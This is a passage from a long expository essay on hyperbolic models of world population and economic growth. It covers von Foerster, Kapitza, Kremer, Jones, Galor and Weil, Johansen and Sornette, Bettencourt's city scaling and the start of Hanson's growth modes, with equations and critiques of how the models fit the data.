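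Contemporaries disagreed about how seriously to take the article. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", while other commentators read his article as a joke about population fears. In 1963, a witness from the chemical industry cited von Foerster's article before a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides. In 1971, it was cited in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to encourage population growth.

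The paper presents the date as avoidable. The line under the title says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and the last part proposes a peoplo-stat to prevent this. The paper also contains a good deal of showmanship. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and his papers show that in an early version humanity would "choke" to death, which he and his students changed to the funnier "squeezed". Still, the subject may have been more than a stunt for him. MacEachern says that he never wrote about human demography again, but he produced a laboratory report called *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future* in 1966.

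Von Foerster most likely meant the historical fit seriously and the date as a warning. That doesn't entirely excuse the failure, because the warning rested on a claim about where growth was heading without deliberate control, and growth was about to slow anyway. The article treated self-regulation as something humanity would have to organise, but in most countries it came about through the separate decisions of millions of families.

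### Kapitza's repair

In the 1990s the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza tried to keep the hyperbola for the past while removing the infinity. If N is a constant C divided by the years left, the number of people added each year is C divided by the square of the years left. At the critical date this becomes infinite. Kapitza argued that the law must fail when population would have to change greatly within the span of a human life, because people need time to grow up and have children. He therefore added a second term to the denominator:

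people added per year = C / [(T − t)² + τ²]

Here τ is a length of time characteristic of human life, and T takes the place of the critical date. He estimated C at 186 billion, T at 2007 and τ at 42 years. Centuries before 2007, τ² is tiny beside (T − t)² and the equation is practically the same as the hyperbola. As 2007 approaches, τ² takes over and the yearly increase levels off at C/τ², about 105 million people. After 2007 the increase shrinks again, as a mirror image of its rise. Adding up all the years gives

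N = (C/τ) × arccot[(T − t)/τ]

The arccotangent rises from 0 in the distant past to π in the distant future, so population approaches an upper limit of π·C/τ, or about 14 billion.

Kapitza's formula gives much more accurate totals than von Foerster's. It gives 5.3 billion for 1990 and 6.2 billion for 2000, both in line with the UN estimates, and 8.9 billion for November 2026, about 7 percent too high. Kapitza had the advantage of data from three decades in which growth was already slowing. But his result shows that a population can follow a hyperbola closely for many centuries without heading for a singularity. No one could have told from estimates for the years before 1800 which of the two equations was right.

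Kapitza's model fits the population data better than it explains them. The length of a human life is a good reason why the yearly increase can't become infinite, but a ceiling alone would produce linear growth, with the same 105 million people added every year forever. The decline in the yearly increase after 2007 comes from the symmetrical shape of the formula, which contains nothing about why people have fewer children. The model's percentage growth rate also peaks too late and too low, at 1.7 percent around 1989, about 25 years after the real peak and noticeably below it. For 2023 the model adds 92 million people, while the real increase was about 74 million. Because the yearly increase in his equation is always positive, population can level off but never fall, whereas the UN expects it to fall after 2084.

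## Kremer's model: more people, more inventions, more people

Von Foerster and his students let the growth rate rise with population and estimated the strength of the effect from the data. Three decades later, Kremer proposed an economic mechanism for it. Growth models of the time already implied that a larger population invents faster, but economists usually dismissed this as contrary to the evidence. Kremer argued that it holds for the world as a whole over thousands of years, and he used it to derive hyperbolic population growth.

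### From technology to people and back

Kremer starts with a formula for output:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and Kremer usually sets it at two-thirds. Because land is fixed, he sets T to 1 and drops it. Doubling technology doubles output, but at that value of α, doubling the population raises output by only 59 percent, since twice as many people work the same land.

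Income per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1). It rises with technology and falls as population grows. In a Malthusian regime, population grows when income is above a subsistence level m and shrinks when income is below it. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, population adjusts at once, so income always equals m:

A·p^(α−1) = m, and therefore p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3, so doubling technology can support eight times as many people. For any α, the population growth rate is 1/(1−α) times the technology growth rate.

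The other half of the model concerns invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, each invention improves technology for everyone. Technology therefore grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two halves gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α)

This is the general equation with B = 1, so population would become infinite in finite time if nothing intervened, as Kremer notes.

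The p in this rule counts everyone who shares ideas, usually across more than one country. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire when Kremer wrote, but Belgians could use inventions from all over the world. Poor, populous countries such as China and India are harder to explain because their research productivity was low, so Kremer considers what happens if research productivity depends on income. Extra people then add inventors but also make everyone poorer. With α at two-thirds, a population increase from causes outside the model slows invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. This matters less over the long run, because population grows in response to better technology and income stays at m.

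### When ideas get harder to find

The simple model implies that each person adds a fixed percentage to technology. The economist Charles Jones objected that productivity growth should then have sped up after the Second World War, as population rose, and it had not. Kremer adopted Jones's more general rule:

dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how strongly research output rises with population. It is below 1 if inventors duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if contact and specialisation make each of them more productive. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new research. If φ = 1, each person adds a fixed percentage to technology, as before. If φ = 0, each person adds a fixed absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology grows. If φ is negative, the absolute amount also shrinks as technology grows.

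Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·p^ψ/A^(1−φ). Under the Malthusian regime A is proportional to p^(1−α), so the growth rates of both technology and population are proportional to

p^(ψ − (1−α)(1−φ))

The exponent on p is the scale effect B. It is positive, and the model therefore has a finite-time singularity, when

ψ/(1−α) > 1−φ

The condition compares two effects of better technology. When technology improves by 1 percent, maintaining the same percentage growth rate takes about 1−φ percent more research. The same improvement supports 1/(1−α) percent more people, who do ψ/(1−α) percent more research. Growth accelerates if research increases by more than the 1−φ percent needed.

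Suppose α is two-thirds, ψ is 1 and φ is −1, so each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Doubling technology then quadruples the research needed for each percentage point of growth, but it also supports eight times as many people, so the growth rate doubles. Growth can explode even though the average inventor becomes less productive. Roodman makes the same point about recent evidence that research productivity is falling. The argument works only while better technology keeps bringing in more people or other resources for research.

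Population data can give an estimate of B but not of ψ and φ separately. The data would fit even an extreme case in which people have no effect on invention (ψ = 0) and technology accelerates by itself, with φ at about 4. Kremer rejects this case because technology had roughly doubled since the war, which would have made it grow eight times as fast. More generally, if φ were above 1, the growth rate of technology would rise faster and faster. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by as much again in the twentieth. If φ is therefore at most 1 and B is about 1, ψ must be about 1 or more. Kremer admits φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but finds this implausible.

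### Related models

Kremer adapted his model from Ronald Lee's 1988 model, in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their sizes. A tenfold increase in population therefore adds a fixed amount to a growth rate in Lee's model, whereas it multiplies the growth rate by ten in Kremer's simple model. Lee's solutions are double exponentials with no critical date, and Roodman points out that Kremer's changes restored the possibility of a singularity. A model in which population and invention increase each other can therefore produce a singularity or not.

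Lee and Kremer also explain invention differently. Lee follows the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that, if so, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, yet incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

In the 1970s the political scientist Rein Taagepera modeled population, technology and resources together. In his model, population and technology speed up each other's growth, which is close to hyperbolic while resources are plentiful and slows as resources run short.

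The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues use a pair of equations in which N is population and T is now technology instead of land:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here bT is the number of people that existing technology can support. The first equation is a logistic equation with a rising limit, and the second is Kremer's simple rule for invention. Population adjusts gradually and settles at a constant fraction, a/(a + c), of the limit. It then grows at the rate cN, which is again hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Population can therefore follow a hyperbola even if it always lags behind technology.

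To include output, Korotayev and his colleagues replace technology with S, the output per person above subsistence. With new constants a and b, the equations become dN/dt = aSN and dS/dt = bNS. Dividing the second by the first shows that S rises by b/a for each person added, so in the long run it is proportional to N. Total output above subsistence, S·N, is then proportional to the square of population. Since population is inversely proportional to the time left before the critical date, this output is inversely proportional to the square of that time. That corresponds to B = 1 for population and B = 0.5 for output.

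### Testing the model against the population record

Kremer's simple model predicts that a graph of population growth rates against population will be a straight line through the origin, whereas the line should be flat if technology improves at a pace unrelated to population. Kremer tested this using 37 intervals between 1 million BCE and 1990. In his basic regression, each additional billion people is associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth (standard error 0.03), and the line passes almost exactly through the origin. Starting from the 1960 population, growth along this line would become infinite in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date. Kremer also found a positive relation in three other compilations of world population and in separate series for Europe, China and India.

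He then estimated B itself, with and without the intervals that begin in 1970 and 1980, when the demographic transition may already have been slowing growth. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Last interval begins in | Longer intervals count more | All intervals count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.22 (0.112) | 0.91 (0.097) |
| 1980 | 1.03 (0.081) | 1.43 (0.122) |

Roodman quotes the estimate of 1.22. All four estimates are far above zero, so each implies a singularity. But they differ by more than expected from their standard errors, and leaving out the last two intervals raises one estimate and lowers the other. Kremer advised taking them with "a grain of salt". Roodman also criticizes how the regression treats random shocks.

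A more basic objection is that the result may depend mainly on recent centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose steeply. Kremer replies that population growth was speeding up long before the Industrial Revolution, and gives average growth rates for three long periods. The table also shows the average population in each period, calculated from his series.

| Period | Average population (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
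|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 10,000 BCE | about 2 | under 0.00073 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 20 | 0.037 |
| 1 to 1600 CE | 270 | 0.073 |

Growth sped up, but not in proportion to population. From the first period to the second, population rose about tenfold and the growth rate about fiftyfold. From the second to the third, population rose thirteenfold and the growth rate only doubled. Between the first and the third, both rose roughly a hundredfold, as the model predicts, but this comparison relies on Deevey's guesses for the earliest period. The record before 1600 therefore supports a positive B better than a constant B of 1.

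Kremer's tests for a change in the relation give mixed results too. Some versions show a break around 200 BCE or 1800, while others show none. He suggests that people settling new land may have sped up early growth. For the Industrial Revolution, he suggests that social and economic changes made people more inventive, or that a group of related inventions came together.

The regression also can't show that population growth caused the inventions, because other quantities that rose ever faster might fit as well. Kremer found that the calendar year explains almost nothing, but that some exponential functions of the year can replace population in the regression. He defends his explanation by arguing that few obvious economic variables grew that way and that his model follows from an existing economic theory.

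### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test avoids some of these problems by comparing places instead of dates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

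In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, came third. Tasmanians, by Kremer's account, lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had no effect, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

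Kremer also used the simple model to predict population densities. He gave every region the same starting density and land quality, and chose research productivity so that the predicted density for the Old World matched the actual one.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
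| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | none given |

The model correctly predicts similar population densities for Australia and Tasmania despite their very different sizes, because neither had enough people for the feedback between population and invention to become strong. But its prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low, even compared with Kremer's population figure, which is at the low end of published estimates.

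A more serious problem is that matching the Old World requires a research productivity about six times the value implied by the regression on world population. At that productivity, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573, whereas world population was actually growing by about 0.25 percent a year. As possible explanations, Kremer cites an underestimate of population in 10,000 BCE, differences in land quality, and barriers within the Old World, such as the Sahara. Starting with a world population of 10 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the predicted American density to about 0.2. The test therefore supports the ranking much better than it supports the exact equation.

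The ranking has other possible explanations. There are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. A larger landmass usually has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so its people might have begun farming sooner even if the number of inventors made no difference. Much of Australia is desert. Tasmania and Flinders Island may also be better evidence of how small groups lose skills than of how large ones gain them. Kremer leaves such losses out of his main model, though he mentions that including them could create paths to extinction.

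Even so, the comparison is valuable evidence that population size affected technology. In a single data series for the whole world, it's hard to tell which came first, because better technology also raises population. Here the initial differences in population came from differences in land area. The comparison also ends before industrialisation, so modern growth cannot explain the result.

### How the loop broke

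The simple model cannot explain why population growth slowed after the 1960s. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, women had almost five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. In a fuller version, Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies, reaches a maximum and then falls as people become rich. He also lets population take time to adjust.

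At first the fuller version behaves much like the simple one, because technology improves slowly and a small rise in income is enough for population to keep pace. As inventions come faster, population has to grow faster to keep up, which requires a higher income. Eventually the necessary growth rate exceeds the maximum. If α is two-thirds and population can grow by at most 2 percent a year, this happens when technology improves by more than 0.67 percent a year. Income then rises well above subsistence, and families have fewer children as they become richer, so population growth slows without any famine or environmental collapse.

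In Korotayev's first pair of equations, the growth rate a(bT − N) can rise without limit, so population always keeps up with technology. The break in Kremer's model therefore comes from a limit on human reproduction that the simpler equations leave out.

Once population no longer follows technology, the explosion condition no longer applies. With a constant population, dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ has a singularity only if φ is above 1, which Kremer had ruled out. If φ = 1, technology grows at a constant percentage rate. If φ is below 1, technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling when population is constant, and settles at ψ·n/(1−φ) when population grows at a steady rate n. Kremer estimated ψ at 1.2 and φ at 0.4 by assuming that technology grew by 2 percent a year and population in the leading economies by 1 percent. With these values, technology grows twice as fast as population in the long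 run, and its growth rate falls toward zero if population stops growing.

Kremer assumes the fall in population growth, citing other research on fertility, but Jones (1999; journal version 2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, derives it from people's choices. In his model, people divide their time between working and raising children. When wages are very low, a rise makes subsistence easier to afford, so people have more children. When wages are high, time away from work means giving up more income, so people have fewer. Death rates fall as consumption rises. Together, these effects first raise population growth and then reduce it.

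Before that turning point, Jones's condition for an industrial revolution is essentially Kremer's explosion condition, that inventions must outweigh the shortage of land. Jones's simulation starts in 25,000 BCE and produces thousands of years of nearly constant income, followed by an industrial revolution, but it overpredicts population. To match population exactly, he adds temporary drops in productivity, such as one around the time of the Black Death, and changes in the share of output that goes to inventors.

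In Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas a year rises about 110,000-fold between the start and the twentieth century. He attributes a factor of 108 to a larger population, about 4 to earlier discoveries that make research easier, and 245 to a rise in the inventors' share, which he interprets as better property rights. If the share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, the simulated industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

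Jones did not measure property rights. He assumed that inventors received 5 percent of output in the twentieth century and, for earlier periods, calculated the share that would make the model fit the population figures. The factor of 245 could therefore include anything else that made people more inventive, such as schooling or the scientific method. Still, the exercise shows that a model with Kremer's feedback may need a large additional cause to reproduce the actual history.

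When the inventors' share is held constant after 2000, Jones's simulated population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years after the real peak, and population levels off above 25 billion around 2100. Growth in consumption per person peaks at over 2.5 percent a year around 2125 and then gradually fades to zero, although consumption itself keeps rising. Growth fades because Jones assumes that birth and death rates both approach zero among very rich people, so population stops growing.

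*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) gives a different reason for the fall in fertility. They argue that parents respond more to the speed of technological change than to their income. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations, but rapid change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them more. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

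In Galor and Weil's model, a small population at first invents too slowly to make schooling worthwhile. As the population grows, technology advances faster, until parents begin to educate their children, and educated children speed up progress further. Rising income initially lets families afford more children as well as more schooling, so population growth increases. Once income is comfortably above subsistence, further increases no longer lead families to have more children. The demand for schooling continues to rise, and population growth falls.

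This explanation fits the simultaneous rise in schooling and fall in births, but the rising value of parents' time, which is Jones's explanation, could have contributed too. Galor (2012) later compared the proposed triggers of the transition, and Roodman cites his work for the view that demand for education was the main one. Galor and Weil caution that their account is meant for Europe and its offshoots. Countries developing today can import technology and medicine, so the technology they use depends much less on the size of their own population.

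In Galor and Weil's model, education keeps technology growing even after population growth has slowed. If population becomes constant, technology and income per person grow at a steady rate. If population keeps growing, technological progress continues to speed up, and if population shrinks, progress slows. Galor and Weil make no firm prediction about which will happen.

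## Models that read the singularity as a crisis: oscillating growth and cities

In Kremer's model, population growth slows because families have fewer children, and nothing special happens at the critical date. Two other groups, both led by physicists, took the critical date more seriously and expected growth to end in a crisis or an abrupt change. Sandberg calls such a singularity a "complexity disaster". Johansen and Sornette looked for accelerating oscillations in population and stock prices and arrived at a date of 2052, give or take ten years. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, measured how cities change with size and concluded that a growing city needs increasingly frequent innovations to avoid collapse.

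### Growth that oscillates faster and faster

Johansen and Sornette derive hyperbolic growth from a logistic equation whose carrying capacity K rises in proportion to p^δ, where p is population. If δ is above 1, K soon exceeds p by so much that the limit hardly matters. Growth then follows the general equation with B = δ, and p is proportional to (t_c − t)^z, with z = −1/δ.

If δ is below 1, population catches up with the carrying capacity and stops growing. This mechanism therefore needs a B of at least 1, which puts z between −1 and 0. But Johansen and Sornette's fits to world population gave z between about −1.2 and −1.9, so B was only 0.5 to 0.8. They also work through a model like Kremer's, with capital as well as technology, which allows such values. In that model, population, capital and technology speed up one another's growth, so they all reach infinity on the same date. They use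 this to explain why their fits to population and stock prices gave similar dates.

The data wobble around any power law. To describe the wobbles, Johansen and Sornette made the exponent a complex number, z + iω, where i is the square root of −1. The real part of (t_c − t)^(z+iω) is

(t_c − t)^z · cos[ω·ln(t_c − t)]

The cosine repeats each time the number of years left before the critical date shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω). In the best fit to world population, ω was 6.3, so the factor was 2.7. If one peak comes 1,000 years before the critical date, the next ones come about 370, 137 and 51 years before it. Physicists call such a curve a log-periodic power law because it is periodic in the logarithm of the time left.

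Similar oscillations appear in materials close to breaking, where damage comes in bursts. Ide and Sornette's *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* models these oscillations with two opposing forces. A positive feedback drives growth, and a restoring force, such as pressure on a limited carrying capacity, pulls the system back. The frequency of the swings increases with their size, so they speed up as they grow. The model shows that population could follow this pattern, but it doesn't establish whether the historical figures do.

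### The fitted dates

Johansen and Sornette used 18 United Nations population estimates from year 0 to 1998. They also used De Long's output series, the Dow Jones stock index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871 and several regional indices from the twentieth century.

Johansen and Sornette found that many different curves fitted almost equally well when they let the critical date vary. For a first test, they therefore chose dates such as 2040, 2050 and 2060 in advance and checked whether the data fell on a straight line in a log-log plot. They applied only this test to world output and the regional indices. The agreement of these data with a date near 2050 is weak evidence because they chose the date beforehand instead of estimating it from the data.

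For output and the stock indices, they also applied the power law to the logarithm of the quantity instead of the quantity itself. They found an exponent of about −1 for most of the indices. An exponent of exactly −1 makes the growth rate proportional to the square of the logarithm of size. This growth law resembles Moravec's second rule and differs from the one they derived for population.

Three series were long enough to estimate the date:

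| Series | Curve | Constants to fit | Critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Power law | 4 | 2078 |
| World population | With oscillations | 7 | 2056 |
| Dow Jones | Power law | 4 | 2068 |
| Dow Jones | With oscillations of changing frequency | 9 | 2053 |
| S&P | Power law | 4 | 2067 |

Without oscillations, all three dates fall between 2067 and 2078, so the date of 2052 depends on adding them. A second solution for population with oscillations gave 2079. For the Dow, the second-best fit gave 2046, with an error less than 0.01 percent larger than that of the best fit, and the third-best gave 2067.

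The margin of ten years comes from refitting the population curve after removing some of the data. Removing the earliest estimates made little difference, but the end of the series mattered more:

| Last population figure | Fitted critical date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| Late 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Johansen and Sornette set the 1970 result aside as discrepant, and the other results range from 2043 to 2062. With thirty years of new data, the estimated critical date moved 28 years later, so it stayed about sixty years away instead of getting thirty years closer, as a real singularity would have.

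They also cite Nottale, Chaline and Grou, who fitted a log-periodic law to the dates of 14 economic crises since the Neolithic and got a critical date of 2080, give or take 30 years. The two date ranges overlap, but the analyses found different oscillations, since the intervals between crises shrink by a factor of 1.32, compared with 2.7 for the population waves.

The Dow fit also gave nearer-term forecasts for the index of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although Johansen and Sornette warned against trusting the curve close to the singularity. The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 by the end of 2026, it would have had to grow to two and a half times that level in little more than two and a half years.

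### Is the population slowdown a finite-size effect?

The population growth rate had already been falling for three decades when Johansen and Sornette published. They explained the decline as a finite-size effect, the physicists' term for the way limited size and friction always smooth out a singularity in a real system. By their figures, the growth rate peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the critical date. Because 80 years is only 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied, they took the slowdown as a sign that humanity was entering the transition.

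The 4 percent figure depends on where the series starts. The same 80 years are 0.7 percent of the time from 10,000 BCE to 2050, but 32 percent of the time from 1800 to 2050. The argument would be more convincing if the width of the rounding came from something other than the data series, such as the length of a human life, which Kapitza tried to use.

Two observations could count against the reply. First, if only the last stretch of the curve bends, the fitted critical date should stay roughly where it is as new data arrive, but it moved later by almost a year for each year that passed. Second, the forecast of a transition around 2052 will have failed if population growth keeps declining through the 2040s and 2050s without any abrupt change in how people live or how the economy grows. But Johansen and Sornette make such a failure hard to establish, because their scenarios for the new regime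 include a severe recession, a gradual move to an ecologically balanced society, and renewed growth through settling other planets.

A decade later, Hüsler and Sornette (2011) returned to the population data in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*. For 1850 to 1965, a power law with a singularity fitted better than an exponential, with B at about 2. This is far above the 0.5 to 0.8 of the earlier fits, so the estimate depends heavily on the period and the formula. For 1970 to 2008, the two curves fitted equally well, and Hüsler and Sornette preferred the exponential because it is simpler. They thought growth was settling at about 1 percent a year, which would give more than 13 billion people by 2079. On that reading, ordinary exponential growth followed the acceleration, a much milder change than the one forecast in 2001.

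*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gives the rounding a definite form. It fits population with the curve

N = C / √[(t_s − t)² + τ²]

where t_s is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030 this is practically a hyperbola, but population peaks in 2030 and then falls. The UN expects growth to continue until 2084, so this version could fail within a few years. It already fits the growth rate poorly. On this curve the rate is highest 32 years before the peak, in 1998, at 1.6 percent a year, which is too late and too low, as in Kapitza's model.

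### Do the oscillations only fit noise?

Adding the oscillations cut the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter of its previous size. If the errors at different dates were independent, three extra constants would be very unlikely to reduce the error that much by chance, but errors in population carry over from one date to the next. The data also cover only about three and a half waves.

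*Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* shows how such waves can arise from noise alone. Adding up random fluctuations smooths out the fast ones and leaves the slow ones, and in a short series the result can look like a regular log-periodic wave. *Statistical Significance of Periodicity and Log-Periodicity with Heavy-Tailed Correlated Noise* reports that in simulated earthquake records, this effect combined with a rough power-law acceleration was likely to produce oscillations as regular as those in real records. The clear peak Johansen and Sornette found in the frequency spectrum for population therefore doesn't establish that the oscillations have a cause other than noise.

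Researchers have tested the method most often on stock markets, where its supporters use it to forecast crashes. Feigenbaum, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, studied changes in the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987, because changes are much less correlated from day to day than price levels are. The oscillations were statistically significant for the whole period from 1980, but not when he left out the last year. The best fit to the shortened series put the crash in June 1986. The formula also fitted prices before a dip of less than 1 percent in 1985.

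In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen answered that oscillations help a fit to "lock-in" on the critical date, and that they themselves would not have forecast so far ahead. Feigenbaum stood by his result in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*. *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) offers the method some support on this point, because in one comparison on simulated data, fits to data ending further from the transition were not significantly less accurate than fits to data ending closer to it.

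The critical date is hard to estimate even when the model is correct. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that changing the date and the phase of the oscillation together hardly affects how well the curve fits. They also generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula, with realistic noise added. From about 60 trading days before the crash, the estimates were right on average, but single estimates had a standard deviation of about half the time left. A 95 percent range would therefore run from zero to twice the estimated time left. If the same proportion held for population in 1999, the range around 2052 would run from 1999 to about 2105, although the noise in population figures is different.

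Brée and colleagues also criticise measuring uncertainty by changing where the data begin and end, which is how Johansen and Sornette got their figure of ten years. They see no guarantee that the resulting spread matches the real uncertainty, and think published ranges are probably too narrow.

The method's record on actual crashes is disputed too. Its supporters claimed that it gave few false alarms for the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008, because all five bubbles they identified came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues counted 12 falls of more than 15 percent within 12 weeks in that period, only two of which were among those five crashes. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) adds that researchers rarely test how well the seven-constant formula fits or report how sensitive its constants are.

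### How cities change with size

Bettencourt, West and their colleagues began with present-day cities instead of a historical curve. They fitted the relation Y = Y₀·X^β to cities in the United States, China and Europe, where X is a city's population and Y is a total such as wages or patents. If β is 1, doubling the population doubles the total, and if β is above 1, larger cities have more per person. The last column of the table shows how the amount per person changes when a city's population doubles.

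| Quantity | Number of cities | β | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 331 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 287 | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages, US | 361 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing, US | 316 | 1.00 | none |
| Electrical cables, Germany | 380 | 0.87 | −9% |
| Petrol stations, US | 318 | 0.77 | −15% |

Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the high exponents to social contact, which spreads ideas as well as disease and crime. The low exponents describe infrastructure, which more people can share in a larger city. People also walk faster in larger cities, whereas larger animals have slower heart rates.

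### Why innovations must come ever faster

To turn these measurements into a theory of growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assume that a city spends all its resources on upkeep and growth. Upkeep costs R per person per year, and adding a person costs E. The city's population then follows

dX/dt = (Y₀/E)·X^β − (R/E)·X

The ratio of the city's output to its upkeep is q = (Y₀/R)·X^(β−1). The percentage growth rate is then (R/E)·(q − 1).

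When β is below 1, q falls as the city grows, and growth stops when output only just covers upkeep. When β equals 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, a larger city has a larger surplus per person and grows faster. As upkeep becomes small compared with output, the equation approaches the general one with B = β − 1, so population reaches infinity in finite time. The wait is

E/[(β − 1)·R] × ln[q/(q − 1)]

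The feedback also works in reverse. If q falls below 1, the city shrinks, which lowers q further and makes it shrink faster.

For example, take a city of one million with β = 1.15, output 20 percent above upkeep, and E/R = 20 years, roughly the time Bettencourt and colleagues give for a person to become productive. The city starts out growing by 1 percent a year:

| Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) | Years to double | Years to the singularity |
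|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 54 | 239 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 35 | 185 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 25 | 151 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 19 | 126 |

No city can obtain unlimited resources. Suppose shortages halve a city's output when it reaches eight million people. Output drops from 64 percent above upkeep to 18 percent below it, and the city starts to shrink by 0.9 percent a year. The decline then accelerates toward 5 percent a year. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that only a major innovation can prevent this, by changing the conditions and starting a new cycle of growth.

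If resources run short each time the population doubles, and an innovation immediately restores the old conditions, the city needs its first innovation after 54 years and the next three after a further 35, 25 and 19 years. The intervals keep shrinking, and infinitely many of them fit into the original 239 years. Sandberg points out that the series of cycles therefore also ends in a singularity, unless innovations fail to keep up.

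The cycles get shorter only if each innovation leaves Y₀/R and the other constants about the same, yet Bettencourt and colleagues say that each cycle has new constants. If the city of eight million came out of its crisis with output again only 20 percent above upkeep, its next singularity would be 239 years away, as before. The equation also has no term for a limited stock of resources, so the shortage that causes the crisis is an extra assumption.

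Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of one million has about 50 years before its singularity. Their approximate formula gives this figure if β is about 1.1, but the formula omits the ratio R/Y₀, which is equivalent to setting Y₀ equal to R. Under that condition, a city of one million would produce four times its upkeep and grow by about 15 percent a year.

The historical evidence comes from New York, whose growth rate shows periods of acceleration that become successively shorter, with brief slowdowns between them. The formula fits the timing of these periods well with β = 1.09. This supports the theory, but New York is only one city, and much of its growth came from migration, which the equation does not represent.

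### From a comparison of cities to a history of the world

The exponents are open to dispute, partly because they depend on where a city ends. Bettencourt and colleagues used areas that include commuters, but acknowledged that more detailed boundaries would be desirable. If the boundaries missed a fifth of the people who belong to the largest cities but counted all the wages earned there, the estimate of β would be about 0.05 too high, assuming those cities were a hundred times the size of the smallest. That error is large because the time to a singularity depends on β − 1, which is only 0.12 for wages.

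The statistical fit is also less impressive than it looks. City size accounts for 96 percent of the variation in total wages, mainly because larger cities have more workers. The published figures imply that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in wages per person and a tenth of the variation in patents per person. With so much scatter, it is hard to tell a power law from other curves that rise slowly with size.

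Even accurate exponents would not show what happens as a city grows, because they compare different cities in a single year. Large cities may have more patents per person because inventors and research firms move there from smaller places. These moves raise the exponent even if the country as a whole invents no more than before. The same effect cannot occur for the world as a whole, which cannot draw people or firms from elsewhere.

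Changes over time can also come from Y₀, which a comparison within one year treats as constant. World income per person has risen nearly fourteenfold since 1820, but with β at 1.15, a tenfold increase in population would raise output per person by only 41 percent. City size alone therefore explains little of modern growth. The equation also assumes that a city turns its surplus into more people, much as in the Malthusian regime that most of the world has left. Sandberg suggests applying the same equation to economies with increasing returns. This would avoid that assumption, but the exponent would then have to be estimated from the history of economies instead of a comparison of cities.

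## Hanson's model: history as a series of exponential growth periods

Bettencourt and colleagues theorize that each innovation starts a new cycle of accelerating growth. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead proposed that the economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time and then moves to a much higher steady rate. He calls these periods growth modes and counts three in human history, which he labels hunting, farming and industry. On Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he said that each change of mode made the economy double at least fifty times faster.

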